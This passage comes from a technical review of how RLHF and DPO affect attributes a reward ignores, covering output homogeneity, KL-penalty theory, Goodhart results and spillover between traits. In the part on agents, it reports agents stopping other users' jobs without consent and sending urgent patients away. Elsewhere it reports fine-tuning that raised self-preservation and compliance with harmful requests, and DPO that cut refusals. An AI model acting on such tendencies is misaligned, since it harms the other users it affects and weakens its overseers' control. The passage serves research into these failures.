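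Unequal scores are a bigger problem for variety of opinion. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's. If the reference model writes both equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy writes A about 58 times as often as B, so a 60–40 split among raters becomes 98–2 among responses. *Diverse Preference Learning* proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. It proposes weighting the two parts of the penalty separately, so that a developer can encourage more entropy without also pulling the policy back to the reference model.

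GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a weak penalty, tend to make the ideal policy itself concentrated. Real training can also fall short of the ideal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very simple language models with β = 0.02, starting from eight random base models. On average, 99.6% of their outputs became valid, but entropy fell towards zero. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a stronger penalty keeps more variety but lowers accuracy on the training task.

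### How alike are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chats and sampled 50 responses to each from each of 25 models at temperature 1. They used an embedding model to score how close any two responses were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

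These numbers need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original study's models, looking at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains above this baseline.

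Counting ideas gives a clearer picture for one request. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 recent models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 responses from the older models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they would do so today. The evidence shows that models' answers are concentrated, as the survey of 21 models' values also found, but it doesn't show that they are more concentrated than people's.

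Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models give similar scores to equally good responses. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs, then compared the human averages with the scores of six leading reward models. The correlation dropped substantially among responses that people rated about equally, and where raters disagreed. Some of the first drop is expected, because those responses differ little in quality, which leaves little for a score to track. But arbitrary score gaps between equally good responses still matter in training, because a weak KL penalty magnifies them.

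### Better stories that are more alike

People may copy the models' lack of variety into their own work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an online experiment in which some short-story writers could get ideas from a language model. Readers judged their stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories were also more similar to one another than those by people working alone.

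A reader who compared one story from each group would tend to choose the one written with AI ideas, and would be right that it was the better story. The drawback is noticeable only across the whole collection. Doshi and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off with the AI but writers together produce a narrower range of stories. The experiment compared writers with and without AI ideas, not models with different training, so it doesn't show how preference training affects that range.

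### When every user has an agent

Widespread use of AI can affect more than variety. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users share a limited resource. In 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, it compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

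Some of the failures would be hard for a single user to see. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. A user whose own jobs finished on time might well prefer such an agent in a comparison, because the other users' losses wouldn't appear in the response.

Other failures were visible in a single conversation. In a simulated clinic, agents often sent urgent patients away with a waiting-list place or a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book a same-day visit before ending the call and to act on information from other callers, such as relatives. The success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A rater could easily reward an agent for booking the visit, so comparisons could probably teach this part of good group behaviour.

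The 1/N argument is also weak for a group of four, where one agent can use up most of the budget. A rater could compare records of two whole runs and choose the one that was better for the group. This would be much harder with a million users. *Worse Together* tested instructions and system design, not preference training, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from such comparisons.

### Can training compare sets of responses?

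The argument about the slogans rules out a fixed score for each response, but a score can also depend on what else the policy writes. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, use this idea to choose preference pairs. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The method puts responses with scores near the top in one group and those near the bottom in another.
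3. It takes the most unusual response in the top group as the chosen one, and the most typical response in the bottom group as the rejected one.
4. DPO then trains the model on these pairs in the usual way.

If 13 of 16 slogans are versions of A, three are versions of B, and all score well, DivPO picks a B as the chosen response because B is more unusual. A response can count as unusual if it has a low probability under the model, if it contains rare words, or if a language model picks it out as different.

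In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. It named more than 10% of them Astrid. On average across the three attributes, 24% of the values in its valid answers were unique. Ordinary DPO with fresh samples reduced this to 9%, while DivPO raised it to 54%. In a task that involved suggesting words for a story, DivPO's outputs were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's at one setting, with a 6.4% drop in the quality score.

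*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward instead of the pairs. Its method, DARLING, groups responses by meaning and multiplies each response's score by the share of the other responses that differ from it. With six copies of slogan A and two of slogan B, each scoring 2, an A receives 2 × 2/7 ≈ 0.57 and a B receives 2 × 6/7 ≈ 1.71. B's advantage disappears once the two slogans are equally common.

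On a benchmark of variety, reinforcement learning on quality alone reduced Llama 3.1 8B's number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49. DARLING also produced better answers, with a win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 48.7% for training on quality alone. When asked four times where to buy a leather wallet, a larger Llama model answered "Amazon" every time before training, but afterwards suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

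GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus for variety can rank a varied policy above a less varied one with better answers. They propose using several reward functions, which might represent people with different tastes, and scoring a set of responses by the best one for each taste. Suppose half of all bakers like only slogan A and half like only slogan B. A policy that always writes A satisfies half of them, however many slogans it offers. If a policy is equally likely to write A or B each time and offers two slogans, there is a 75% chance that at least one suits a given baker. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the even mix is the only optimum in cases like this. With a single reward function, always giving the same answer can be optimal even if training scores the best of several responses.

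All these methods need information that ordinary votes don't provide, such as a measure of difference between responses or a description of how tastes vary. The choice of information affects what kind of variety a model learns. For example, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies DPO to whole sets of answers, with a varied set as the chosen example and a repetitive one as the rejected example. The varied answers differ in wording but not in meaning, which suits hallucination detection but wouldn't widen the range of opinions.

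The methods also cover only a limited number of responses from one model to one prompt, so they can't detect that a rival company's model recommends the same shop, or that answers to thousands of different prompts share an outlook. More variety wouldn't help with every population effect either. If the model writes a million complaints about drummers, the noise office has to read them all, even if each is worded differently.

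### Measuring the population directly

These limits are a reason to look for population effects after deployment, when the population exists. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that no quality score for single outputs can reveal a collapse in variety, because each output is good on its own. Detecting the collapse requires measuring the whole distribution, which most standard RLHF training doesn't do.

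A provider can estimate the variety D to within about three percentage points by drawing 1,000 random pairs of answers to the same request and counting how many differ. Comparing two responses can therefore reveal variety, if the comparison is about whether they differ rather than which is better. But a provider can measure this only for its own models, so measuring similarity between companies' products would require an outside researcher or regulator with access to several of them.

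Some remedies don't require new training either. Providers can change the instructions that their products add to users' requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety in the pooled answers more than tripled. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, though, so some of the gain may be in wording. In another setting of *Worse Together*, agents placed a shared order before reading messages from other users' agents. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated the failed Opus 5 runs with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read the messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they repeated them without the check.

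Monitoring detects a problem only after it has begun, and it doesn't settle how much variety is enough or how many complaints a noise office should have to handle. Those decisions affect people who don't use the model, which is an argument for making them through public policy rather than raters' votes. Doshi and Hauser also address their findings partly to policy-makers. In a social dilemma, no single writer has much reason to give up the AI's ideas so that everyone else has more varied things to read.

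Developers can still use the results of monitoring in training. If a developer finds from the backlog that each extra letter adds a total of eleven days to other residents' waits, it can subtract a matching penalty from the scores of responses that include a letter, and reduce the penalty when the backlog clears. Someone would still have to decide how many points to subtract for those eleven days.

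## In theory, what does optimisation do to an attribute the reward ignores?

A developer can add a missing attribute to the reward by hand, as when penalising letters because of the noise office's backlog, but most missing attributes never get such a term. According to one theorem, optimisation drives attributes left out of the reward to their lowest possible value. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective implies instead that they mostly stay close to where the reference model had them. Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions.

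### Attributes that compete for a limited resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. They prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. They assume that:

- the attributes share a limited resource, such as time, money or space, and more of any attribute uses up more of it;
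- the objective always rises with each attribute it includes, and doesn't depend on the others;
- the attributes are continuous, so the robot can give up a little of one for a little of another;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the objective never changes, and the robot optimises it fully, with no penalty for moving away from its starting point.

Suppose the limited resource is the length of a reply, capped at 300 words, and the reward rises with every practical detail about how to stop the drumming but ignores anything said about the neighbour. Replacing 40 words about the neighbour with 40 words of practical detail would then raise the score, so the highest-scoring reply spends no words on the neighbour.

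Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that letting an attribute fall to its minimum isn't always a net loss, because the gains elsewhere may be worth more. In their main example, a recommender system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People value the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 5, 7 and 5, a total of 18, and no attribute can go below zero. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement, the optimum is about 7.1 for each and zero for the other two, so the total falls to 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. In the paper's run of this example, the total rose at first and fell later, so early results would have looked encouraging.

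Another theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns typically make it undesirable, because each further gain in revenue is then worth less than the diversity lost to get it.

Leaving attributes out is only one way to simplify an objective. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), suggests also studying objectives that respond to every attribute but are simpler than what people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such objectives. In one example, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the relative weight of the two is wrong, the agent can sacrifice satisfaction completely. Adding a missing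 attribute to the reward therefore helps only if its weight is roughly right.

### What the KL penalty preserves

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has no reason to stay near its starting point, but the KL penalty gives a chat model one. The exact solution from the first section follows in a few lines, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows. For a single prompt, the policy has to maximise

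Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), subject to Σ π(y) = 1

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero. With λ as the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, this means

r(y) − β·(log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the earlier formula, here without its constant Z(x):

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Now let B stand for everything about a response that affects its score, and A for an attribute that doesn't. Tilting multiplies the probability of all responses with the same B by the same factor, so the proportion of them that have A doesn't change:

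π*(A | B) = π_ref(A | B)

The overall frequency of A is the average of these fixed proportions over the new mix of B:

π*(A) = Σ π*(B) · π_ref(A | B)

Training therefore changes how common A is only if A was correlated with B in the reference model. A's frequency also can't leave the range of frequencies it has across values of B in that model.

### Warnings about bystanders

Suppose half of the reference model's replies to a prompt are detailed and half are short. A warning about how the advice could affect bystanders appears in 20% of the detailed replies and 60% of the short ones, which makes 40% of all replies. The reward is 1 for a detailed reply and 0 for a short one, whether or not there is a warning.

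| β | Replies that are detailed | Detailed replies with a warning | Short replies with a warning | All replies with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 20% | 60% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 20% | 60% | 21% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

At β = 0.5, warnings are over a third less common than before optimisation, even though the reward does not penalise them. Their frequency never falls below 20%, however small β is.

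The rate of change has a simple formula:

d E[A] / d(1/β) = Cov(A, r)

The covariance is calculated under the current policy. In the reference model it is −0.1, so as 1/β rises from zero, warnings at first decline by 10 percentage points per unit. At that rate, they would disappear at β = 0.25, but the decline slows because short replies become rare, and the score hardly varies once nearly all replies are detailed. At β = 0.25 the covariance is only −0.007.

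Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the total change in the average of A is exactly the covariance between A and exp(r/β) under the reference model, divided by the average of exp(r/β). They apply this to agreement with users' false beliefs, but it holds for any bounded attribute. If warnings had been more common in the detailed replies (60%) than in the others (20%), optimising the same reward would have raised their frequency from 40% towards 60%.

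The direction of the change can also reverse as the penalty weakens, because a few responses with very high scores eventually dominate. Suppose 1% of the reference model's replies, taken from the detailed half, were full mediation plans that score 3 and always include a warning. Warnings would then appear in 41% of replies before optimisation, 38% at β = 1 and 62% at β = 0.5. A developer who tested only the stronger penalty would wrongly expect the weaker one to reduce warnings too.

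Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. If the system picks at random among equally good replies, the share of replies with warnings in the original example falls to 30% with two samples and 22.5% with four, and again never goes below 20%.

The formula also applies to consequences that don't show in the text, as long as users react to a given reply as they did before. Suppose 30% of users who get a detailed reply later make a formal complaint, compared with 10% of those who get a short one. Then 20% of users complain under the reference model, and about 28% complain under the policy trained with β = 0.5.

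These results hold only if the attribute has no effect at all on the reward. If the reward model subtracted 0.30 points for a warning, the share of detailed replies with one would fall from 20% to 12% at β = 0.5 and 7% at β = 0.25, and would approach zero as β approached zero.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops an unwanted behaviour from increasing. By the same reasoning, a bonus of about 0.35 points for a warning holds warnings at 40% when β = 0.5. The developer has to know that the attribute matters and be able to detect it, so this kind of correction can't help with attributes nobody has thought of.

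### When the penalty is weak or the space is short

As β approaches zero, the ideal policy produces only the highest-scoring responses, in the same proportions as the reference model. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that with no KL penalty at all, every distribution over those responses is equally optimal. For example, a policy that always gives detailed replies earns the maximum reward whether all of them include a warning or none do, and which policy emerges depends on the details of training. Sinha and colleagues add that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards a single answer, so developers have to tune β carefully.

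The floor of 20% exists because a detailed reply can still include a warning. If the attribute and the rewarded feature compete for space, there may be no floor. Suppose a reply has room for ten points. In the reference model, each point is independently a practical step with probability 90% or a remark about the neighbour with probability 10%. The reward is 0.5 per practical step.

| β | Points that are about the neighbour | Replies with at least one such point |
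|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.07% | 0.7% |

For any given number of steps, the tilted policy still keeps the reference model's proportions. But the highest-scoring replies have ten steps, which leaves no room for the neighbour. With a weak enough penalty, the tilted optimum therefore agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. This requires the reward to keep rising until the space runs out. If raters stopped caring about extra steps after the sixth, the other four points would keep their reference proportions.

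### Pushing a continuous attribute into rare territory

The share of replies with a yes-or-no feature such as "detailed" can't exceed 100%, but a continuous feature, such as how assertive the advice sounds, can keep rising. Let B be assertiveness and A consideration for the neighbour, both normally distributed in the reference model with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5. If the reward equals B, the average of B rises by 1/β and the average of A falls by 0.5/β. At β = 0.25, replies are on average four standard deviations more assertive and two less considerate. Because the distribution is normal, the average of A has no lower limit and keeps falling as B rises.

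Whether people are worse off depends on how much they care about A. For each unit of 1/β, the total improves by 0.75 if they value A half as much as B, and falls by 0.5 if they value it three times as much. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a related result for a measure that equals the true goal plus a normally distributed discrepancy, which may be correlated with the goal. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, selecting for ever higher values of the measure keeps improving the goal. When a reward ignores an attribute, the discrepancy is the value of that attribute with its sign reversed, so ignoring an attribute is most dangerous when it is important and varies a lot.

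In practice, nobody knows whether the correlation of −0.5 would still hold four standard deviations out, where the reference model almost never goes. The reward model's own errors matter more there too. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C · (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training data)

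The factor C measures how far the policy has moved from the responses in that data. If the data came from the reference model, C is at most 1.4 in the example with short and detailed replies. If the policy shifts a normally distributed feature by two standard deviations, C is 7.4, and at four standard deviations it is about 3,000. These factors give upper bounds on the error, which may be much smaller.

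Tang and colleagues also examine a common way to stabilise training, which is to clip the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for each response at some threshold before computing the penalty. Above the threshold, making a response more likely no longer raises the penalty applied each time the policy produces it. The tilted optimum assumes the unclipped penalty, so it is only an approximation for systems trained this way.

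### Large errors on a few responses

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a policy trained on a stand-in for the true reward, such as a language model acting as judge. In their simplest case, the reference model rarely produces bad outputs, but the judge scores them too highly. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's replies cites a noise regulation that doesn't exist, and the judge ignores whether the regulation is real but adds 1 point because the reply seems authoritative. The trained policy then cites the regulation in about 5% of replies with β = 0.25, and in about 96% with β = 0.1.

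A developer who checked 1,000 replies from the reference model would expect to find one such case. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore recommend having experts label responses that the optimised policy might favour, with extra weight on its unlikely outputs. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced the problem, but correcting it with labels on ordinary samples did not.

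The penalty can fail more fundamentally if scores have a heavy tail, meaning the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The average of exp(r/β) is then infinite, so the tilted optimum doesn't exist. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, some policies score arbitrarily high on average while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and having no more true value than it does.

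For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion replies. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produces scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 replies, it has the same minimum gain at a KL divergence of only about 0.0025.

In this case, an ignored attribute would hardly change in frequency. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0025 can change the frequency of any attribute by at most about 3.5 percentage points, so the warnings would stay close to 40%. The average reply barely changes, unlike in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. But training achieves nothing useful, and one reply in 10,000 may be anything that gets an enormous score.

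Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would produce a KL divergence of 13, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. A reward with an upper limit cannot have a heavy upper tail.

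However, light tails don't guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if the true value is light-tailed and unbounded above, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They concede that independence probably fails in practice. An ignored attribute is one reason, because it affects both the true value and the error.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish optimisation that becomes useless for the true goal from optimisation that harms it. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi then construct an example in which the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low. In this example, selecting for a high measure drives the goal to its minimum, as in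 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but without the shared resource that the theorem relies on.

### How much should the worst cases count?

Cross and colleagues prove that, across a continuous set of states, an objective can match human values as closely as required and still be catastrophic. Such an objective matches human values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the state people like least, and unlimited optimisation ends there. They stress that although such objectives exist, training may not be likely to produce them.

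The result also applies only in the limit of unlimited optimisation, and a KL penalty can keep a policy far from that limit. In one of the paper's examples, people value the four possible settings of a railway junction at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent's reward is the same except that it gives the crash a value of 1. Suppose the crash has a probability of 0.1% in the reference policy and the other settings are equally likely. At β = 0.1, tilting raises the chance of a crash to 0.7%. The crash becomes the most likely outcome only when β falls below about 0.017. A 0.7% chance of a train crash is still unacceptable, so the error in the reward needs correcting even when the penalty is moderate.

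Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that optimise a fixed objective over outcomes. They argue that a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent would need to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. Their basic proof makes the very pessimistic assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, and argue that the required information would still be enormous.

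But they also prove that even an objective with very little information can improve on the starting point if a KL penalty limits optimisation enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem guarantees that some suitable objective and penalty strength exist, but it doesn't show how to find them or guarantee that every incomplete objective has a safe penalty strength.

### Staying put is good only if the starting point was good

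The KL penalty preserves the reference model's behaviour whether it is good or bad. If 90% of the replies in the example should have included a warning, keeping the rate at 40% would still leave out more than half of the needed warnings. If the reference model never writes a warning, π_ref is zero for every reply that has one, so the tilted policy never writes one either, at any β. Yang and colleagues found that three open models were already highly sycophantic before preference training, so a KL penalty could have kept them sycophantic while working as intended.

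A model can show a behaviour at a reasonable average rate but on the wrong prompts. For example, it might warn about bystanders in 40% of replies because it warns every user who asks about recipes and nobody who asks about neighbours. Optimisation tilts the distribution of replies to each prompt separately and leaves that pattern largely in place.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a stricter safeguard, in which the robot keeps every omitted attribute at exactly its initial value. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective values the included attributes correctly. Holding an attribute constant in the preference data places no such limit on what the policy writes. The KL penalty comes closest to the safeguard when the attribute is unrelated to anything the reward favours, because the attribute's frequency then stays the same.

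The safeguard ensures that people end up no worse off than at the start, but it can't improve the omitted attributes. To improve those, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have the person keep revising the objective. Each version includes the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Under their assumptions, this process converges to the best possible state. The person must be able to see all the attributes, including those missing from the current objective, and know how much each one matters.

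## In practice, do trained models leave ignored attributes alone?

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response independently. An attribute the reward ignores then changes only if it was correlated with something the reward favours. But a neural network uses the same parameters to produce every response, so training on one kind of answer can change unrewarded attributes in answers to prompts outside the training data. In experiments, these changes range from almost nothing to the loss of more than half of a model's refusals.

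### Why real training departs from the ideal

The ideal solution handles each prompt separately, so training on questions about drums would leave answers about tax forms unchanged, but real models carry over what they learn from one prompt to another. Developers rely on this because no training set covers every question, but they can't choose what carries over. As in reward models, traits with overlapping representations can change together, so training for more detail about drums may make answers about tax forms blunter.

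The KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent ignored attributes from changing. Developers usually compute it on responses to the training prompts, so a model trained only on maths problems isn't directly penalised for changing how it talks about neighbours. For models that handle images and text, *CFA* (2026) proposes penalising divergence from the reference model on a separate, fixed set of inputs.

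The formula describes the end point of training, but developers usually stop earlier, so the step size and the order of the examples affect the result too.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analysed a model whose outputs mix an old behaviour, with share w, and a new one. If the two don't overlap and the training examples show only the new behaviour, the loss includes the term log(1/(1 − w)). This term is 0.51 when w is 40%, 0.11 when w is 10%, and zero only when w is zero, so fully minimising the loss removes the old behaviour, however well the model had learned it.

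On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own responses, can preserve an old behaviour if the target distribution retains it. The old behaviour then shifts only to the extent that it overlaps with the new one. In a Gaussian model of the two behaviours, this shift shrinks exponentially as the distance between them grows.

### Raising one trait and measuring the others

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They increased 24 traits one at a time, including sycophancy, cooperation, caring about the user and caring about animals, and measured how the others changed. They used four methods: an instruction in the system prompt to show the trait, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and GRPO with a language model's rating of the trait as the reward. The models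 were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every model received every method.

A language model scored the responses, and the team rescaled the scores so that changes in different traits were comparable. Across 237 successful runs, the other traits changed on average by about a quarter as much as the target (median ratio 0.27). A run that raised its target by 2 units would typically shift the others by about 0.5 each, up or down. The ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model.

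Some of this figure may be noise. The average ignores the direction of each change, so random errors add to it instead of cancelling out. The team also ran each combination only once. But some effects went in the same direction in all three models. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 units. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and lowered caring about the user by 0.52.

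Some of the movement, which the team calls drift, had little to do with the target trait. Qwen3.5-9B tended to show less care for the user (by 0.99 units on average) and to comply with more harmful requests (by 0.56), whatever trait it was fine-tuned for. Across traits, this drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model, so fine-tuning may undo some of the earlier post-training. Fine-tuning on neutral data also shifted traits, by about half as much as typical spillover.

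The team tested several ways of predicting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning:

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation with measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| The model's average drift in its other fine-tuning runs | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
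| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
| The reverse experiment (raising B and measuring A) | 0.18 |

The better predictions all required an experiment on a model. Reasoning about which traits belong together was much less reliable, and for cooperation, predicting from human psychology gave the wrong direction.

The published settings for the GRPO runs list no KL penalty, so the study doesn't show how well one would have held other traits in place. The runs were also short, with at most 15 steps of 80 responses each, and stopped early once the average reward was high enough. The study also didn't use preference pairs or hold the other traits constant. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that examples of one trait contain cues about many others. If a judge gives higher cooperation scores to answers that are also more compliant,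 even ideal training would raise compliance.

### When both responses refuse

DPO provides the clearest case of an attribute that changed in the trained model even though it was constant in most preference pairs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses to each request and marked refusals as better than non-refusals. But the models already refused so often that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, and in those cases a reward model's scores determined which response was preferred.

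After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on test prompts were similar. The team had trained the models only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two recorded responses change relative to each other. Suppose a model can answer a dangerous request with refusal A, refusal B or a compliant answer, and A is the chosen response. These invented figures use β = 1:

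| | Refusal A | Refusal B | Compliant answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
| One possible result | 70% | 7% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Another possible result | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.10 |

In both results A is ten times as likely as B, so the loss is the same, but the model refuses 77% of the time in one and 22% in the other. Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the chosen response becomes less likely even though the loss falls.

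The network's internal geometry affects where the lost probability goes. In the simplest experiments, the team trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely. For any token z other than these two, they prove that

rate of change of log π(z) = k · ⟨W_z, W_c − W_r⟩ + a term that is the same for every z

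Here W_z is the vector the network uses to compute the score of token z, W_c and W_r are the vectors for the chosen and rejected tokens, and k is positive. Suppose the first coordinate of each vector represents agreement, the chosen token "No" is at (−1, 0.5), and the rejected token "Never" is at (−1.5, 0.5). Subtracting W_r from W_c gives (0.5, 0), which points towards agreement because "No" is the milder denial. Training therefore raises the score of "Yes" at (1, 0.5) relative to that of "Maybe" at (0, 0.5), although both training answers were negative.

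For longer responses, the team derived a similarity score:

CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

H_c and H_r are the sums of the network's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. In tests on subsets of a popular preference dataset, a higher score based on these sums always came with a larger fall in the probability of the chosen responses. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the fall. Xie and colleagues found that pairs with similar representations barely train a reward model, but they can evidently change a DPO policy a great deal.

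Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the labels of the tied pairs didn't cause the drop in the refusal rate. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the rate about as much as training on the full dataset, and so did training only on pairs with two non-refusals. The second result is harder to explain, because displacement would then take probability away from compliant answers.

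Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score lowest, so the filter tended to keep pairs that differed in the attribute the training was meant to improve. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The experiments used small models and a narrow set of prompts, and the team notes that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction training.

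DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the two recorded responses. A KL penalty on the policy's own samples would also cover the new compliant answers. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) identifies a related problem. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, DPO can optimise a different objective from the KL-penalised one, and this isn't visible in the loss curve.

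*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) reports a similar side effect in a model trained with DPO as a counsellor. The chosen replies kept the client's goal in view (persistence) and were attuned to the client. When the rejected replies gave up on the goal, the trained model stayed about as persistent as the original, winning 52% of comparisons with it on persistence. When the rejected replies were confrontational, and so presumably also persistent, the trained model won only 40% on persistence but 61% on attunement. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone lowered the win rate for persistence to 35%, though, so the way the pairs were built can't be the only cause.

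### Truthfulness, bias and privacy after preference training

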